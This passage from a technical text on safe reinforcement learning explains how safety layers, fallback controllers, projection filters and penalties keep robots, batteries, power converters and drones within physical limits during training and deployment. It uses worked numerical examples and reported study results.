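This is a quadratic program, which normally requires a numerical solver. Dalal and colleagues avoid the solver by assuming that at most one limit is active at a time, meaning that at most one limit determines the corrected action. They calculate a multiplier for each limit,

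$$\lambda_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{g_i^\top a_{\mathrm{agent}} + c_i - C_i}{g_i^\top g_i}\right)$$

and use only the largest one, λ_j, to correct the action:

$$a^* = a_{\mathrm{agent}} - \lambda_j\, g_j$$

The numerator is the predicted excess over the limit. If no limit would be exceeded, every multiplier is zero and the action passes unchanged.

Suppose the delivery robot is moving at 1.9 m/s with a limit of 2 m/s, and each newton-metre of torque on either of its two wheels adds 0.02 m/s by the next step. The agent proposes 4 Nm on the left and 2 Nm on the right, which would bring the speed to 2.02 m/s, 0.02 m/s over the limit. The multiplier is this excess divided by the sum of the squared torque effects, 0.02 / (0.02² + 0.02²) = 25, so the layer subtracts 25 × 0.02 = 0.5 Nm from each wheel. The corrected torques are 3.5 and 1.5 Nm, and the predicted speed is 2 m/s.

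Suppose a second limit, meant to prevent sharp turns, lets the left torque exceed the right by at most 1 Nm. The speed correction leaves the difference at 2 Nm, which still breaks this limit. The nearest action that satisfies both limits is 3 Nm on the left and 2 Nm on the right, but the formula cannot produce it because it applies only one correction. The size of a multiplier also depends on the units of its limit, so when an action breaks several limits, the largest multiplier may not belong to the most serious violation.

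Dalal and colleagues assumed that at most one limit needs correcting at a time. They considered this reasonable for a robot avoiding obstacles, since usually only one obstacle is closest. They also suggested merging limits, for example by replacing the distances to two walls with the smaller of the two. If the assumption doesn't hold and the limits can't be merged, a numerical solver can handle them all together.

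The formula also omits the actuators' range. If the robot is already moving at 2.5 m/s, it has to lose 0.5 m/s in one step, which takes 12.5 Nm of braking on each wheel. Motors that can apply only 8 Nm will leave the robot above its limit. To reduce this risk, Dalal and colleagues started the correction early. In a simulated corridor one unit wide, their layer acted when the agent's spaceship came within 0.05 units of a wall.

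The researchers tested the safety layer on four simulated tasks, two with a ball in a box and two with a spaceship, and trained ten agents on each. None of the agents with the layer broke a limit during training. Without it, a large share of episodes ended in a violation, even when the researchers penalised the agent for approaching a boundary and tried six widths for the penalty zone. On the spaceship tasks, only the agents with the layer learned to reach the target.

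The count of zero violations excludes those that occurred while collecting data to build the safety layer. The researchers first ran 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task, ending an episode early if it broke a limit. On a real machine, those violations would count too, unless the data came from existing logs or from runs with stricter limits. When the researchers held one random action constant through each episode instead of changing it at every step, the network's predictions became more accurate but the safety layer worked less well.

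A later application to batteries shows how much a safety layer depends on its learned model. In *Balancing SoC in Battery Cells using Safe Action Perturbations*, Yadav, Anshika and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to charge a simulated lithium-ion battery quickly without exceeding 35 °C or 4.2 V. With the safety layer, the average time to reach 80% charge fell from 23.9 to 17.9 minutes. Violations fell from 4.45 to 0.394 per training episode, but that still adds up to nearly 1,200 over 3,000 episodes.

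Part of the reason may be that this layer started untrained and learned alongside the agent. Its network also learns something different from the one in the 2018 method. It outputs a value near 1 for unsafe states and near 0 for safe ones, and the correction uses this value as the coefficient of the charging current. The network does not predict how much a given current will raise the temperature or voltage, so a corrected current is not tied to either limit.

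### Replacement by a fallback controller

A fallback controller makes correction easier because the safety mechanism only has to accept or reject an action. It does not have to compute the distance or direction from the action to the allowed region. The check can therefore be any program that returns yes or no, including one that gives a solver no gradients.

*Safe reinforcement learning for multi-energy management systems with known constraint functions* (Ceusters, Camargo and colleagues, 2022) tested this approach on a simulated site with a gas boiler, a heat pump, a combined heat and power plant, a heat store and a battery. The site has no connection to an outside heat network, so heat production must match demand, though the researchers allowed a mismatch of up to 15%. The agent chooses new settings every 15 minutes.

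Their first method, SafeFallback, works as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. If the action passes the check, the controller carries it out.
3. If it fails, simple rules take over. The combined heat and power plant covers as much of the demand as it can, and the boiler supplies the rest.
4. The agent learns from what actually happened. If the rules took over, it also receives a second record in which its own rejected action earned a lower reward.

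Their second method, GiveSafe, needs no fallback controller. If an action fails the check, the agent receives a penalty and has to propose another for the same state. This repeats until one passes, and the site's equipment keeps its current settings in the meantime. The method doesn't limit the number of attempts. If one proposal in 100 is acceptable, the agent needs 100 attempts on average, and about 37% of the time the first 100 all fail. If no action is acceptable, the loop never ends. The method is therefore a poor fit for a motor that needs a new command every millisecond.

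The table compares both methods with OptLayer, a 2017 projection method, and with an agent that had no enforcement. Performance is the cost of the trained agent without enforcement divided by the cost of each method, so 35.5% means that the method's cost was 2.8 times as high.

| Method | Performance before training | Performance after training | Heat mismatch before training | Heat mismatch after training |
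|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 35.5% | 100% | 146% | 21% |
| OptLayer (projection) | 77.8% | 104.0% | 15.6% | 10.4% |
| SafeFallback | 94.6% | 102.9% | 7.0% | 10.1% |
| GiveSafe | 82.8% | 98.2% | 15.0% | 10.0% |

The pre-training figures come from agents acting at random. SafeFallback starts at 94.6% mainly because most random actions fail the check, so the rules control the site nearly all the time. Training then lowered the cost by another 8%. The agent without enforcement needed almost two and a half simulated years to match SafeFallback's starting point and never brought the mismatch below 15%.

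OptLayer is meant to prevent violations of the 15% limit, but it slightly exceeded the limit before training. It used linear approximations of the equipment. SafeFallback and GiveSafe used models fitted to past data, which also have errors, so they guarantee the limit only as far as the check matches the real equipment. Ceusters and colleagues suggest setting a tighter tolerance to allow for the difference.

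A fallback controller also has to take over while the robot is still in the safe set. At 22% charge, driving to the charger won't work as a fallback if the trip takes 50 Wh.

### Checking more than one step ahead

At 22% charge, projection reduced the robot's request to 38 W. If the robot draws 38 W for the full 15 minutes, its charge is exactly 20% at the end, so the next check allows 0 W. But the robot's computer, sensors and radio use power even when the motors are off. If they draw 20 W, the battery loses another 5.3 Wh over the next 15 minutes, and the charge drops to 18.9%, which is below the limit even though each check was correct for its own step.

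As in a consumption Markov decision process, the check has to set aside v, the energy the robot will need to reach a charger after this step. The highest allowed power is then

$$p_{\max} = \frac{\eta_{\mathrm{dis}}\,(E_t - E_{\mathrm{floor}} - v)}{\Delta t}$$

where E_t is the energy in the battery and E_floor is the energy at the 20% floor. If the charger is 8 Wh away, the robot has 2 Wh to spare, which allows 7.6 W for 15 minutes. That does not even cover the electronics, so the robot has to leave for the charger now.

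*Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning* (Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff, 2022) applies this idea to a house with solar panels, a grid connection and two batteries. The house must always be able to run for an hour if the grid fails. The controller works backwards from the end of that hour in 60 one-minute steps. At each step it finds the charge levels from which the batteries can meet the expected demand and still reach an acceptable level one minute later. This gives the set of charge levels that are safe now, and the controller projects each action so that the next state stays in this set.

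A minimum for the total charge would not be enough. Each battery holds between 0.34 and 6.54 kWh and can deliver at most 3.5 kW. Suppose the house needs 5 kW for the hour. One full battery stores enough energy but cannot deliver it fast enough. The other battery has to supply at least 1.5 kW, so it needs about 1.5 kWh above its own minimum.

The researchers simulated 50 days with each of three controllers. With the full check, the stored energy never fell short of the safe level by more than 0.00000006 kWh, which they attribute to the solver's rounding. Without the one-hour check, the same trained agent fell short by up to 0.40 kWh. An agent trained only with a penalty for low charge fell short by up to 0.67 kWh. All three controllers kept each battery within its ordinary charge limits, so checking only those limits would not have revealed the shortfalls.

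The protection raised the average daily cost by 7% compared with the penalised agent, because the batteries had to hold energy in reserve. It covers outages of up to one hour, provided forecasts of demand and sunshine are never wrong by more than a fixed amount. The calculation took at most 0.23 seconds, short enough for decisions made once a minute.

### Current limits in converters and motor drives

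A one-step check is often enough for electrical current, because voltage changes the current almost immediately and can usually reduce it again in the next step. In simplified form,

$$i_{t+1} = i_t + \frac{\Delta t}{L}\,(u - R\,i_t - e)$$

where u is the applied voltage, R the resistance and L the inductance, which slows changes in the current. The voltage e opposes the supply. In a power converter it comes from a capacitor at the output, and in a motor it comes from the motor's own rotation.

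Wan, Xu and Dragičević (2023), in *Safety-Enhanced Self-Learning for Optimal Power Converter Control*, used predictions of current to protect a converter that turns direct current into alternating current. Every 20 microseconds, the agent chooses one of seven output voltages by switching transistors on or off. The controller predicts the resulting current and, if it would exceed 20 A, replaces the choice with a safe one.

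With the converter's inductance of 2.5 mH, a net voltage of 300 V raises the current by 2.4 A in one step. The agent may apply this voltage when the current is 17 A but not when it is 18 A. Because there are only seven options, the controller could also check them all in advance and mask the forbidden ones.

In simulation, an agent without the check exceeded 20 A early in training, by enough to damage a real converter. The agent with the check stayed below the limit throughout and learned faster. When the researchers ran the trained agent on a physical converter, its output had 2.19% distortion, close to the 1.97% of a predictive controller with an accurate model. This test covered only the finished policy, and the researchers left safe learning on a real converter for future work. They also cite a 2023 paper by Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid on power electronics as an example of checking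 actions directly against the limits.

The check can be unsafe if the controller uses the wrong inductance. If the true inductance is 30% lower than the controller's value, 300 V raises the current by 3.4 A instead of 2.4 A. For a starting current of 17.5 A, the controller predicts 19.9 A and accepts the action, but the current reaches 20.9 A. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend setting the controller's limit below the current that the hardware can withstand.

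For a direct-current motor, rearranging the equation gives the highest allowed voltage:

$$u_{\max} = R\,i_t + e + \frac{L\,(i_{\max} - i_t)}{\Delta t}$$

For example, a motor might have a 24 V supply, a 10 A limit, a resistance of 0.5 ohms, an inductance of 1 mH and a new command every 0.1 milliseconds. When the current is 9.5 A and the motor is turning fast enough that e is 12 V, the controller may apply up to 21.75 V. If a jam stops the wheel, e falls to zero and the maximum drops to 9.75 V. The controller therefore needs up-to-date measurements of both speed and current.

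This check also cannot keep the current within its limit if the robot moves too fast. If the robot rolls down a hill so fast that e reaches 30 V, the motor acts as a generator. Even with the full 24 V opposing it, the current settles at (24 − 30) / 0.5 = −12 A, which is over the limit in the other direction. To prevent this, the controller has to limit the robot's speed before the current exceeds its limit.

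### Using a mask and projection together

Chen and colleagues combined their mask with a projection that corrects any forbidden action the mask misses. To measure each layer's contribution, they trained five agents, then tested them with different layers switched off. The table shows averages per agent for April to June 2020, when electricity prices in New York varied unusually little. Profit is per two-week window. In every row, a separate rule also discouraged trades that would not cover the cost of the battery's wear.

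| Active layers | Forbidden requests | Corrected by projection | Violations of the limit on power changes | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask and projection | 0 | 0 | 0 | $18.04 |
| Mask only | 0 | 0 | 0 | $18.04 |
| Projection only | 2,259 | 2,259 | 0 | $17.28 |
| Neither | 2,257 | 0 | 23 | $14.31 |

Without the mask, about a third of the 6,720 actions each agent requested in this test were forbidden. The policies had not learned the limits and depended on the mask to stay within them. Projection corrected all of the forbidden requests, and no requests needed correction when the mask was on. In an earlier test period with ordinary prices, removing both the mask and projection led to 28 violations.

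Only about 1% of the forbidden requests in the last row led to a recorded violation. Chen and colleagues do not break down the rest. Some may have been attempts to discharge an empty battery or charge a full one, which a simulated battery may simply not carry out.

The agents earned least without enforcement, so it did not reduce profit here. They still earned less than a model predictive controller with the same price forecasts, making $18.04 to its $22.94 in the later period and $30.59 to its $36.77 in the earlier one. The gap in the later period is uncertain because it is smaller than the variation between the five agents. The battery moved only about 2.2 MWh in two weeks, less than a quarter of its capacity, so the study is a weak test of how well the layers protect a battery in heavy use.

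### Enforcement only at deployment

Engineers who train a policy in simulation can wait until it is finished to add enforcement. Safarzadeh Ravajiri and colleagues trained their household battery policy with penalties for leaving the permitted charge range, then added a projection. The projection checks a whole day's schedule of 96 steps rather than correcting one action at a time. If the schedule would break a charge limit at any point, a solver changes the power levels as little as possible over the whole day while keeping the policy's decisions about when to charge, discharge or do nothing.

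In a year-long test on ten households, a policy trained on data from a single household produced schedules that broke a charge limit on 457 of 3,650 days, by 0.31 kWh on average and 0.64 kWh at most in a 10 kWh battery. The projection kept every schedule within the limits and barely changed the total cost, which fell from $17,810 to $17,804. A policy trained on all ten households stayed within the limits every day without correction.

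These policies learned from gradients calculated through a model of the battery, not by trial and error. For comparison, the researchers also trained a reinforcement learning agent with PPO, which kept within the charge limits on only six of ten test days. With the projection, the agent kept within them on all ten, and its cost fell from 23% to 18% above that of a conventional optimiser.

Safarzadeh Ravajiri and colleagues prove that the projection always finds a schedule within the charge limits, whatever the policy proposes. The proof relies on the battery always being able to do nothing. In their model, a battery that neither charges nor discharges keeps its charge, so it stays within the limits all day. The delivery robot has no such option away from its charger, because its electronics drain the battery even when it stands still. For the robot, the projection would need to account for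 that drain and include a route back to the charger, and it could still fail to find a schedule if the robot started the day too far from the charger.

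## What enforcement does to learning

A filter that changes an agent's commands also changes what the agent can learn from them. Oh et al. cite several papers arguing that filters hinder learning and limit how good the final policy can be. Filters can also cause chattering, where the machine jerks back and forth near its limit. This happens when an agent that does not account for the filter keeps commanding a forbidden action and the filter keeps correcting it.

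Adding a filter to a finished policy can make it less successful at its task. In *X-Safe*, Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) tested this on a simulated robot arm that had learned by imitation to pick a can out of a cluttered bin. Without a filter, the arm succeeded in 73.3% of attempts but was in collision in 31.3% of time steps. Their filter reduced collisions to 0.04% of time steps, but success fell to 66.4%. With an older filter, success fell to 53.2%. When the researchers replaced their filter's fallback controller, which moves the arm away from obstacles, with one that stops the arm, success fell to 44% because the arm got stuck.

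Beaudin et al. expected some loss of performance, because the filter puts the policy in situations that it did not encounter in training. They recommend training with the filter in place. Oh et al. have proved that this eliminates the loss under ideal conditions.

### The filtered decision process

Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the machine. Let F(s,a) be the command that the machine carries out when the agent requests action a in state s. The filter is perfect if it meets two conditions everywhere in the largest safe set, Ω*:

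- F(s,a) is always a safe action, so the machine stays in Ω*.
- If a is already safe, F(s,a) = a.

The filtered decision process is the Markov decision process that the agent faces with this filter in place. Its states are those in Ω*, and the agent may request any action a. The reward is r(s, F(s,a)), and the next state also depends on F(s,a) instead of a.

The agent does not need to be told that a limit exists. Suppose a robot is so close to a wall that it must brake at 1 m/s² or harder. If the agent commands it to speed up, the robot brakes at 1 m/s² instead, and the agent treats this as part of how the robot behaves near walls.

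### Why a perfect filter need not reduce performance

The theorem has three parts. The machine never leaves the safe set during training, whatever actions the agent requests. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered process under the same conditions, such as enough exploration. An optimal policy for the filtered process, run behind the same filter, gets as much reward as the best policy that never breaks a limit.

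The first claim follows from the definition of the filter, and the second from the fact that the filtered process is itself an ordinary Markov decision process. The third needs a short argument. Let V(s') be the value of the next state. The best an agent can do from state s is then the same in both problems:

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \Bigl[ r\bigl(s,F(s,a)\bigr) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s') \Bigr] = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{safe}}(s)} \Bigl[ r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s') \Bigr]$$

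On the left, the filter turns any action the agent requests into a safe one, so the left side cannot exceed the right. The filter also passes every safe action through unchanged, so the left side cannot be smaller. Because γ is below 1, applying this equation repeatedly leads to a single solution for V, so V is the same for both problems.

The result also covers nearly optimal policies. If a policy's return is within 1 point of the best possible in the filtered process, the commands it produces earn a return within 1 point of the best safe policy's.

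### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires the largest safe set, which engineers can rarely compute. A filter based on a smaller set is still safe, but the agent can learn only the best policy within that set. Suppose a robot can brake at 2 m/s² but its filter assumes 1 m/s². When the robot is 1 m from a wall, the filter limits it to 1.41 m/s instead of 2 m/s, however long it trains. If the filter's set is too large, the robot can break its limits.

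An overcautious filter does particular harm when it needlessly blocks actions in high-reward situations, but none when it forbids a useless corner of a warehouse. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a filter before the policy and, for this reason, gives extra weight to situations with high rewards.

Every training episode must also start in the safe set. This is easy to arrange in a simulator. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) draws a random starting state and keeps it only if the predictive safety filter can find a safe plan from there. Someone has to make sure that a real delivery robot starts each episode with enough charge to reach a charger.

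Finally, the filter must not change over time, and its response must depend only on the state and the requested action. If the filter reacts to motor temperature but the agent cannot observe that temperature, the same request can have different effects in states that look identical to the agent. A filter that engineers keep updating during training causes a similar problem.

The theorem compares the best policies in the two problems. It does not cover how long learning takes, and an agent may stop improving well before it finds the best policy.

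### Tests on a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested two imperfect filters on a two-wheeled car in Safety-Gymnasium. In one task, the car had to reach a goal without hitting any of four pillars or crossing a surrounding wall. In the other, it earned reward for driving quickly around a circle inside a wall. The car had 72 sensor readings in the first task and 40 in the second. That is far too many to calculate the safe set on a grid, so the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a fallback controller and a network that estimates whether a state is safe.

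The rollout-based filter is a form of model predictive shielding that simulates up to 100 steps ahead to check that the fallback controller can bring the car to a stop. The value-based filter uses the network's estimate instead. The researchers trained soft actor-critic behind each filter and compared it with constrained policy optimization (CPO) and with soft actor-critic whose episodes ended at a violation. They trained each method five times per task.

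With the rollout-based filter, the car never broke a limit in training. The value-based filter allowed some violations because its network makes errors, but fewer than either baseline. Both filtered agents matched or exceeded the baselines' final returns. On the circle task, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned faster and earned a higher return than any other. An unfiltered car that drives fast near the circle often hits the wall, so it wastes more of its training. On the goal task, the shortest route often avoids the obstacles, and the filter made little difference to learning speed.

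These results fit the theorem but do not confirm it directly, because nobody knows the return of the best safe policy on these tasks. The comparison also leaves out the training of the filter's fallback controller, which took 2 million simulated steps, compared with 100,000 for the goal task and 150,000 for the circle task. The violation counts do not include those 2 million steps. The rollout-based filter also needs a simulator that matches the machine.

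Experiments on other tasks also show that filters can help. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents in a grid world with lava reached a high reward early in training when a filter blocked risky moves. An unfiltered agent also learned the task reasonably well but fell into the lava throughout training.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) extend the theorem to two-player games in *Turning Safety into Competence*. They trained four-legged robots to run past an opponent to a touchdown line. A robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. In simulation, robots that trained and played with the same filter won more often than robots trained with eight other safe learning methods. The theorem for games assumes perfect filters and an opponent that also stays within its limits.

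### Action aliasing

A filter can make the best policy harder to find, even if that policy is the same with and without the filter. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) analyses a problem called action aliasing, in which the filter replaces many different forbidden actions with the same allowed one.

Suppose a motor has a torque limit of 3 Nm. Requests for 4 Nm and 9 Nm both result in 3 Nm and earn the same reward, so the agent cannot tell that 4 was closer to the limit. If the best torque is 2 Nm and the value of applying a torque a is −(a − 2)², the value of a request u is

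$$Q(u) = \begin{cases} -(u-2)^2 & \text{if } u \le 3 \\ -1 & \text{if } u > 3 \end{cases}$$

Above 3 Nm, the value does not change with the requested torque, so its gradient is zero. An agent that requests 4 Nm therefore gets no signal from the gradient that a lower torque would be better. Exploration may help, because noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 Nm puts about 2% of the agent's requests below 3 Nm. With the same noise, an agent that requests 9 Nm will almost never try a torque that low. The same problem occurs when clipping leaves a Gaussian policy's mean far past a bound.

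With several motors, the agent loses only part of the signal. Suppose two wheel torques may add up to at most 6 Nm. Projection turns requests for (4, 4) and (6, 6) into (3, 3), but it turns (5, 3) into (4, 2). The agent can still learn how to divide the torque between the wheels, but not that it requests too much torque in total. Where two limits meet in a corner, the agent can lose the signal in both directions.

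### Filter in the environment or in the policy

Engineers can place a projection filter in the environment or in the policy. With the filter in the environment, the learning algorithm has access only to the requested action, and the critic has to learn the filter's effect from experience. With the filter in the policy, the critic evaluates the executed action, and the algorithm calculates how a change in the request would change that action.

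Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best possible return is the same in both cases. The request still goes through the same filter to the same machine, and only the boundary between agent and environment moves. For some algorithms, even the training updates are identical. Advantage actor-critic (A2C), for example, uses a stochastic policy and a critic that evaluates states but not actions. Its updates depend on the rewards, the states and the probability of the requested action, which are the same in both cases.

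The placement matters for algorithms with a deterministic policy, which follow the critic's gradient with respect to the action. With the filter in the environment, a perfect critic would be flat above 3 Nm, as in the example. A real critic is a neural network with errors, and these may leave enough of a slope for the agent to improve. With the filter in the policy, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dQ}{du} = \frac{dQ}{da}\cdot\frac{da}{du}$$

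For a request of 4 Nm, the executed torque a is 3 Nm. The critic correctly finds that a lower torque would be better, since dQ/da = −2. But a small change in the request does not change the executed torque, so da/du = 0 and the product is zero. For the two wheels, the derivative is a matrix:

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial u} = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix cancels any gradient that would raise or lower both torques equally. The algorithm calculates the matrix exactly, so no critic error can restore the missing gradient. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expected aliasing to do more harm when the filter is part of the policy.

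### Penalties for corrected actions

The usual remedy with the filter in the environment is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter corrects a request:

$$r' = r - w\,\lVert u - a \rVert^2$$

With w = 1, the penalty is 1 point for a request of 4 Nm and 36 points for a request of 9 Nm. The value was flat above the limit, but its slope is now −2 at 4 Nm and −12 at 9 Nm, which pushes both requests down towards the limit.

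When the filter is part of the policy, changing the reward does not help because the filter's derivative is still zero. Researchers instead add the squared correction to the policy's training loss. This term includes only the current correction and moves a request no further than the limit. Markgraf and colleagues propose a penalty critic, a second network that takes the requested action and predicts the sum of present and future penalties. Training with this critic can move requests well inside the limit if that avoids later corrections.

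They tested all these versions on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering around obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. The table shows average returns over seven training runs with TD3, an algorithm with a deterministic policy. Higher returns (closer to zero) are better. For each remedy, the table gives the result from the best of four penalty weights, which somewhat overstates how well the remedies work.

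| Task | Environment | Environment, reward penalty | Policy | Policy, extra loss | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, placing the filter in the policy worked much worse than placing it in the environment on every task except the pendulum, as the theory predicts. With a remedy, it caught up, and in statistical tests one of the two improved policy versions always did at least as well as the environment version with a reward penalty. However, placing the filter in the policy took about 3 to 12 times as much computing time. Returns also varied widely, especially on the obstacle task, so the smaller differences mean little.

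The building task shows that penalizing corrections can reduce the return. The filter kept the battery charge and the indoor temperature within limits. Without a penalty, it corrected about 17 requests per simulated day. A reward penalty with a weight of 0.1 cut this to about 3, and a weight of 1 cut it to zero, but the return fell from −16.1 to −18.7 and then to −23.1. The agent had learned to avoid corrections but did worse on comfort and electricity costs. With A2C, the same penalties slightly improved the return, so the effect depends on the algorithm as well as the task.

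A large penalty can even increase corrections. On the obstacle task with A2C, a weight of 1 raised the average number of corrections per episode from 57 to 100 and lowered the return from −19.5 to −50.2. An obstacle was always between the robot and its goal, so the best safe action was often right at the limit. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the poor results on this task to the difficulty of balancing performance against safety.

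### What remains when the filter is removed

An agent trained with a safety filter may not have learned the limit at all. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested this on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly a figure-eight in five seconds. The limits on its position were 5% tighter than the path, so following the path exactly would break them. The drone could earn up to 1 point in each of 250 steps.

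In one study, researchers trained agents behind a predictive safety filter, with different penalties for actions the filter corrected, then tested each agent with and without the filter. For comparison, they trained an agent with no filter and no penalty.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
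| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a weight of 0.1 or 1, the agents flew well with the filter and almost completely failed without it. Action aliasing may explain this, since the agent had little reason to request a good command as long as the filter turned its bad requests into good ones. At a weight of 10, the average return was the same with and without the filter, but the results varied much more without it.

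Return measures only how closely the drone followed its path. No agent broke the limits with the filter, but all of them did without it, including the one with a penalty weight of 100. Larger penalties only made violations less frequent.

The first row shows the opposite problem, in which an agent that trained without a filter lost about 22 points when the researchers added one. Training with the filter recovered up to 14 of those points. It also made the drone's commands smoother, cutting their rate of change by more than half at a weight of 1. An agent trained without a filter but with a well-chosen penalty for violations scored almost as high with the filter added, at 210.3. But that agent broke a limit in 67% of its training steps, compared with 0.22% for the agents that trained with the filter. Violations still occurred with the filter because the researchers let it exceed a limit slightly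 when it could not find a plan.

The filter made each training step about five times slower, although the agents needed fewer steps. On a real quadrotor, with five flights per agent, the agent trained with the filter had a return of 316.1, compared with 263.5 for an agent trained without a filter or penalty. Here too, an agent trained with a penalty for violations did nearly as well, with 311.7.

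### Training a policy to work without the filter

Sometimes engineers want to remove the filter because it is too slow. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, study teams of drones that must not collide. Their filter has to consider all pairs of drones together. With 20 drones, it takes 16.9 milliseconds per step, a third of the time available. A trained policy takes 0.6 milliseconds per drone and needs no communication.

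In simulations with three drones and four obstacles, drones trained with soft actor-critic behind the filter collided in 98.3% of episodes when the filter was switched off. Gadipudi and colleagues give two reasons. Because of aliasing, the critic overrates dangerous requests that the filter had always corrected. The filter also kept the drones out of near-collisions, so the training data contained almost no examples of how to get out of one.

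To address aliasing, they used implicit Q-learning, which learns only from the commands that the drones actually carried out. This alone reduced the share of episodes with a collision to 8%. To supply the missing examples, they generated artificial states in which drones were close to colliding, computed the filter's response to each, and trained the policy to imitate those responses. This step, called distillation, needs no flying. With both changes, drones that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes.

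The researchers also prove a bound on how much imitation errors can reduce safety for drones that control their velocity directly. The filter uses control barrier functions to stop a drone's approach at a safety margin around each obstacle. If the policy never exceeds the permitted approach speed by more than ν, the drone can enter the margin by at most ν/k, where k is the filter's gain, however long it flies. With k = 2 per second and a margin of 0.1 m, the drone can approach up to 0.2 m/s too fast at every step without hitting the obstacle.

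This guarantee depends on the policy's errors staying small in every state it reaches. For drones that control their acceleration, the time between commands can use up most of the margin, so the researchers relied on tests. Even 1,800 episodes without a collision cannot rule out a collision rate of about one in 600. When 16 drones flew with a policy trained on three, 7% of episodes had a collision. After distillation, the limit is therefore learned rather than enforced, though the policy learns it much better than policies usually do from penalties.

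### Keeping the filter and penalising corrections

If the filter can stay in place during deployment, it is less clear that the agent should also learn to avoid triggering it. Wu and colleagues add no penalty for triggering the filter, because the policy adapts to it as long as training and deployment use the same one. *FAITH* (2026), a method for robots with many joints, also leaves safety out of the task reward so that the two do not compete. The theorem supports this choice, since it applies to the original reward. A penalty changes the reward, and the best policy under the new reward may stay further from the limit than necessary.

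The main argument for a penalty is that it restores some of the signal that aliasing removes. It can also make the machine run more smoothly. In the quadrotor tests, raising the penalty weight from 1 to 10 halved the rate of change of the commands and lowered the return by 3.4 points, or 1.6%.

A penalty also provides some protection against errors in the filter, because an agent that usually stays inside its limit relies on the filter's model less often. An agent that constantly pushes against the limit relies on the model at every step, so if the model overestimates a robot's braking power, the robot will repeatedly stop too late. A policy can perform well under enforcement while a third of its own requests are forbidden, as researchers found when they switched off the grid-battery agents' mask.

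A reasonable approach is to keep the filter, start with a small penalty and compare returns with the filter on. The right penalty weight depends on the size of the task reward. In the quadrotor tests, a weight of 1 gave the best return with the filter on, but in the building task with TD3, every weight tested made the return worse.

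## Learning when the limit or the machine is not fully known

A safety filter needs a specified limit and a way to predict what each command will do. Often one of these is missing. For example, nobody may have measured how hot the delivery robot's motors get with a new payload. The agent then has to learn this while the limit already applies.

### Why some prior knowledge is necessary

Suppose the robot reaches a kind of floor it has never driven on. The floor may be safe, or the robot may skid on it and break its limit. The robot's observations so far fit both possibilities, so it has to behave the same way in either case. Driving onto the floor risks breaking the limit, while never doing so may mean giving up a usable route. No learning algorithm can avoid this choice, because the robot may break the limit the first time it drives on the floor.

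Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, write that without prior knowledge of the safety measure, it is impossible to guarantee that every visited state is safe. If that measure can jump from one state to the next, measuring it in one state gives no information about the neighboring states. They add that the agent must start in a safe state.

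Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe a related problem with penalties. Once an agent stops taking dangerous actions, it no longer receives the penalties that taught it to avoid them. They replace the penalty with a safety index that rises before a collision, for example when an obstacle is close and getting closer. Their agents had no violations in tests after training, but did have some during training. The index also depends on prior knowledge, since someone had to choose a formula that combines distance and closing speed.

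Researchers fill the gap with four kinds of knowledge, often in combination:

- A safe start is a state, setting or policy that already keeps the limit, such as walking at 1 m/s.
- A bound on how fast the risk changes lets a measurement at one speed say something about nearby speeds.
- A fallback controller can end an experiment before it breaks the limit. This works well for motor heat, which builds up over minutes, but not for a skid.
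- Past data or demonstrations show what happened when someone else operated the machine.

### Safe exploration with confidence bounds

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) combined the first two in an algorithm called SafeOpt. It searches for a machine's best setting while testing only settings it can already certify as safe. Its applications included spinal cord stimulation, where a bad setting could harm a patient.

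SafeOpt predicts the result of each setting with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both an estimate and a measure of uncertainty. The uncertainty is small near settings that the algorithm has tested and large far away from them. For a motor temperature that depends on walking speed v, the upper confidence bound is

$$u_t(v) = \mu_{t-1}(v) + \beta_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(v)$$

where μ is the estimate, σ is its standard deviation and β sets how cautious the bound is. The algorithm also needs a number L, the most by which the temperature can change per unit of speed. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz constant. With a limit T_max, the certified speeds after each test are

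$$S_t = \bigcup_{v \in S_{t-1}} \bigl\{ v' : u_t(v) + L\,|v' - v| \le T_{\max} \bigr\}$$

A new speed is safe if the temperature would stay within the limit even in the worst case, where the temperature at an already certified speed is as high as possible and rises as steeply as possible between that speed and the new one.

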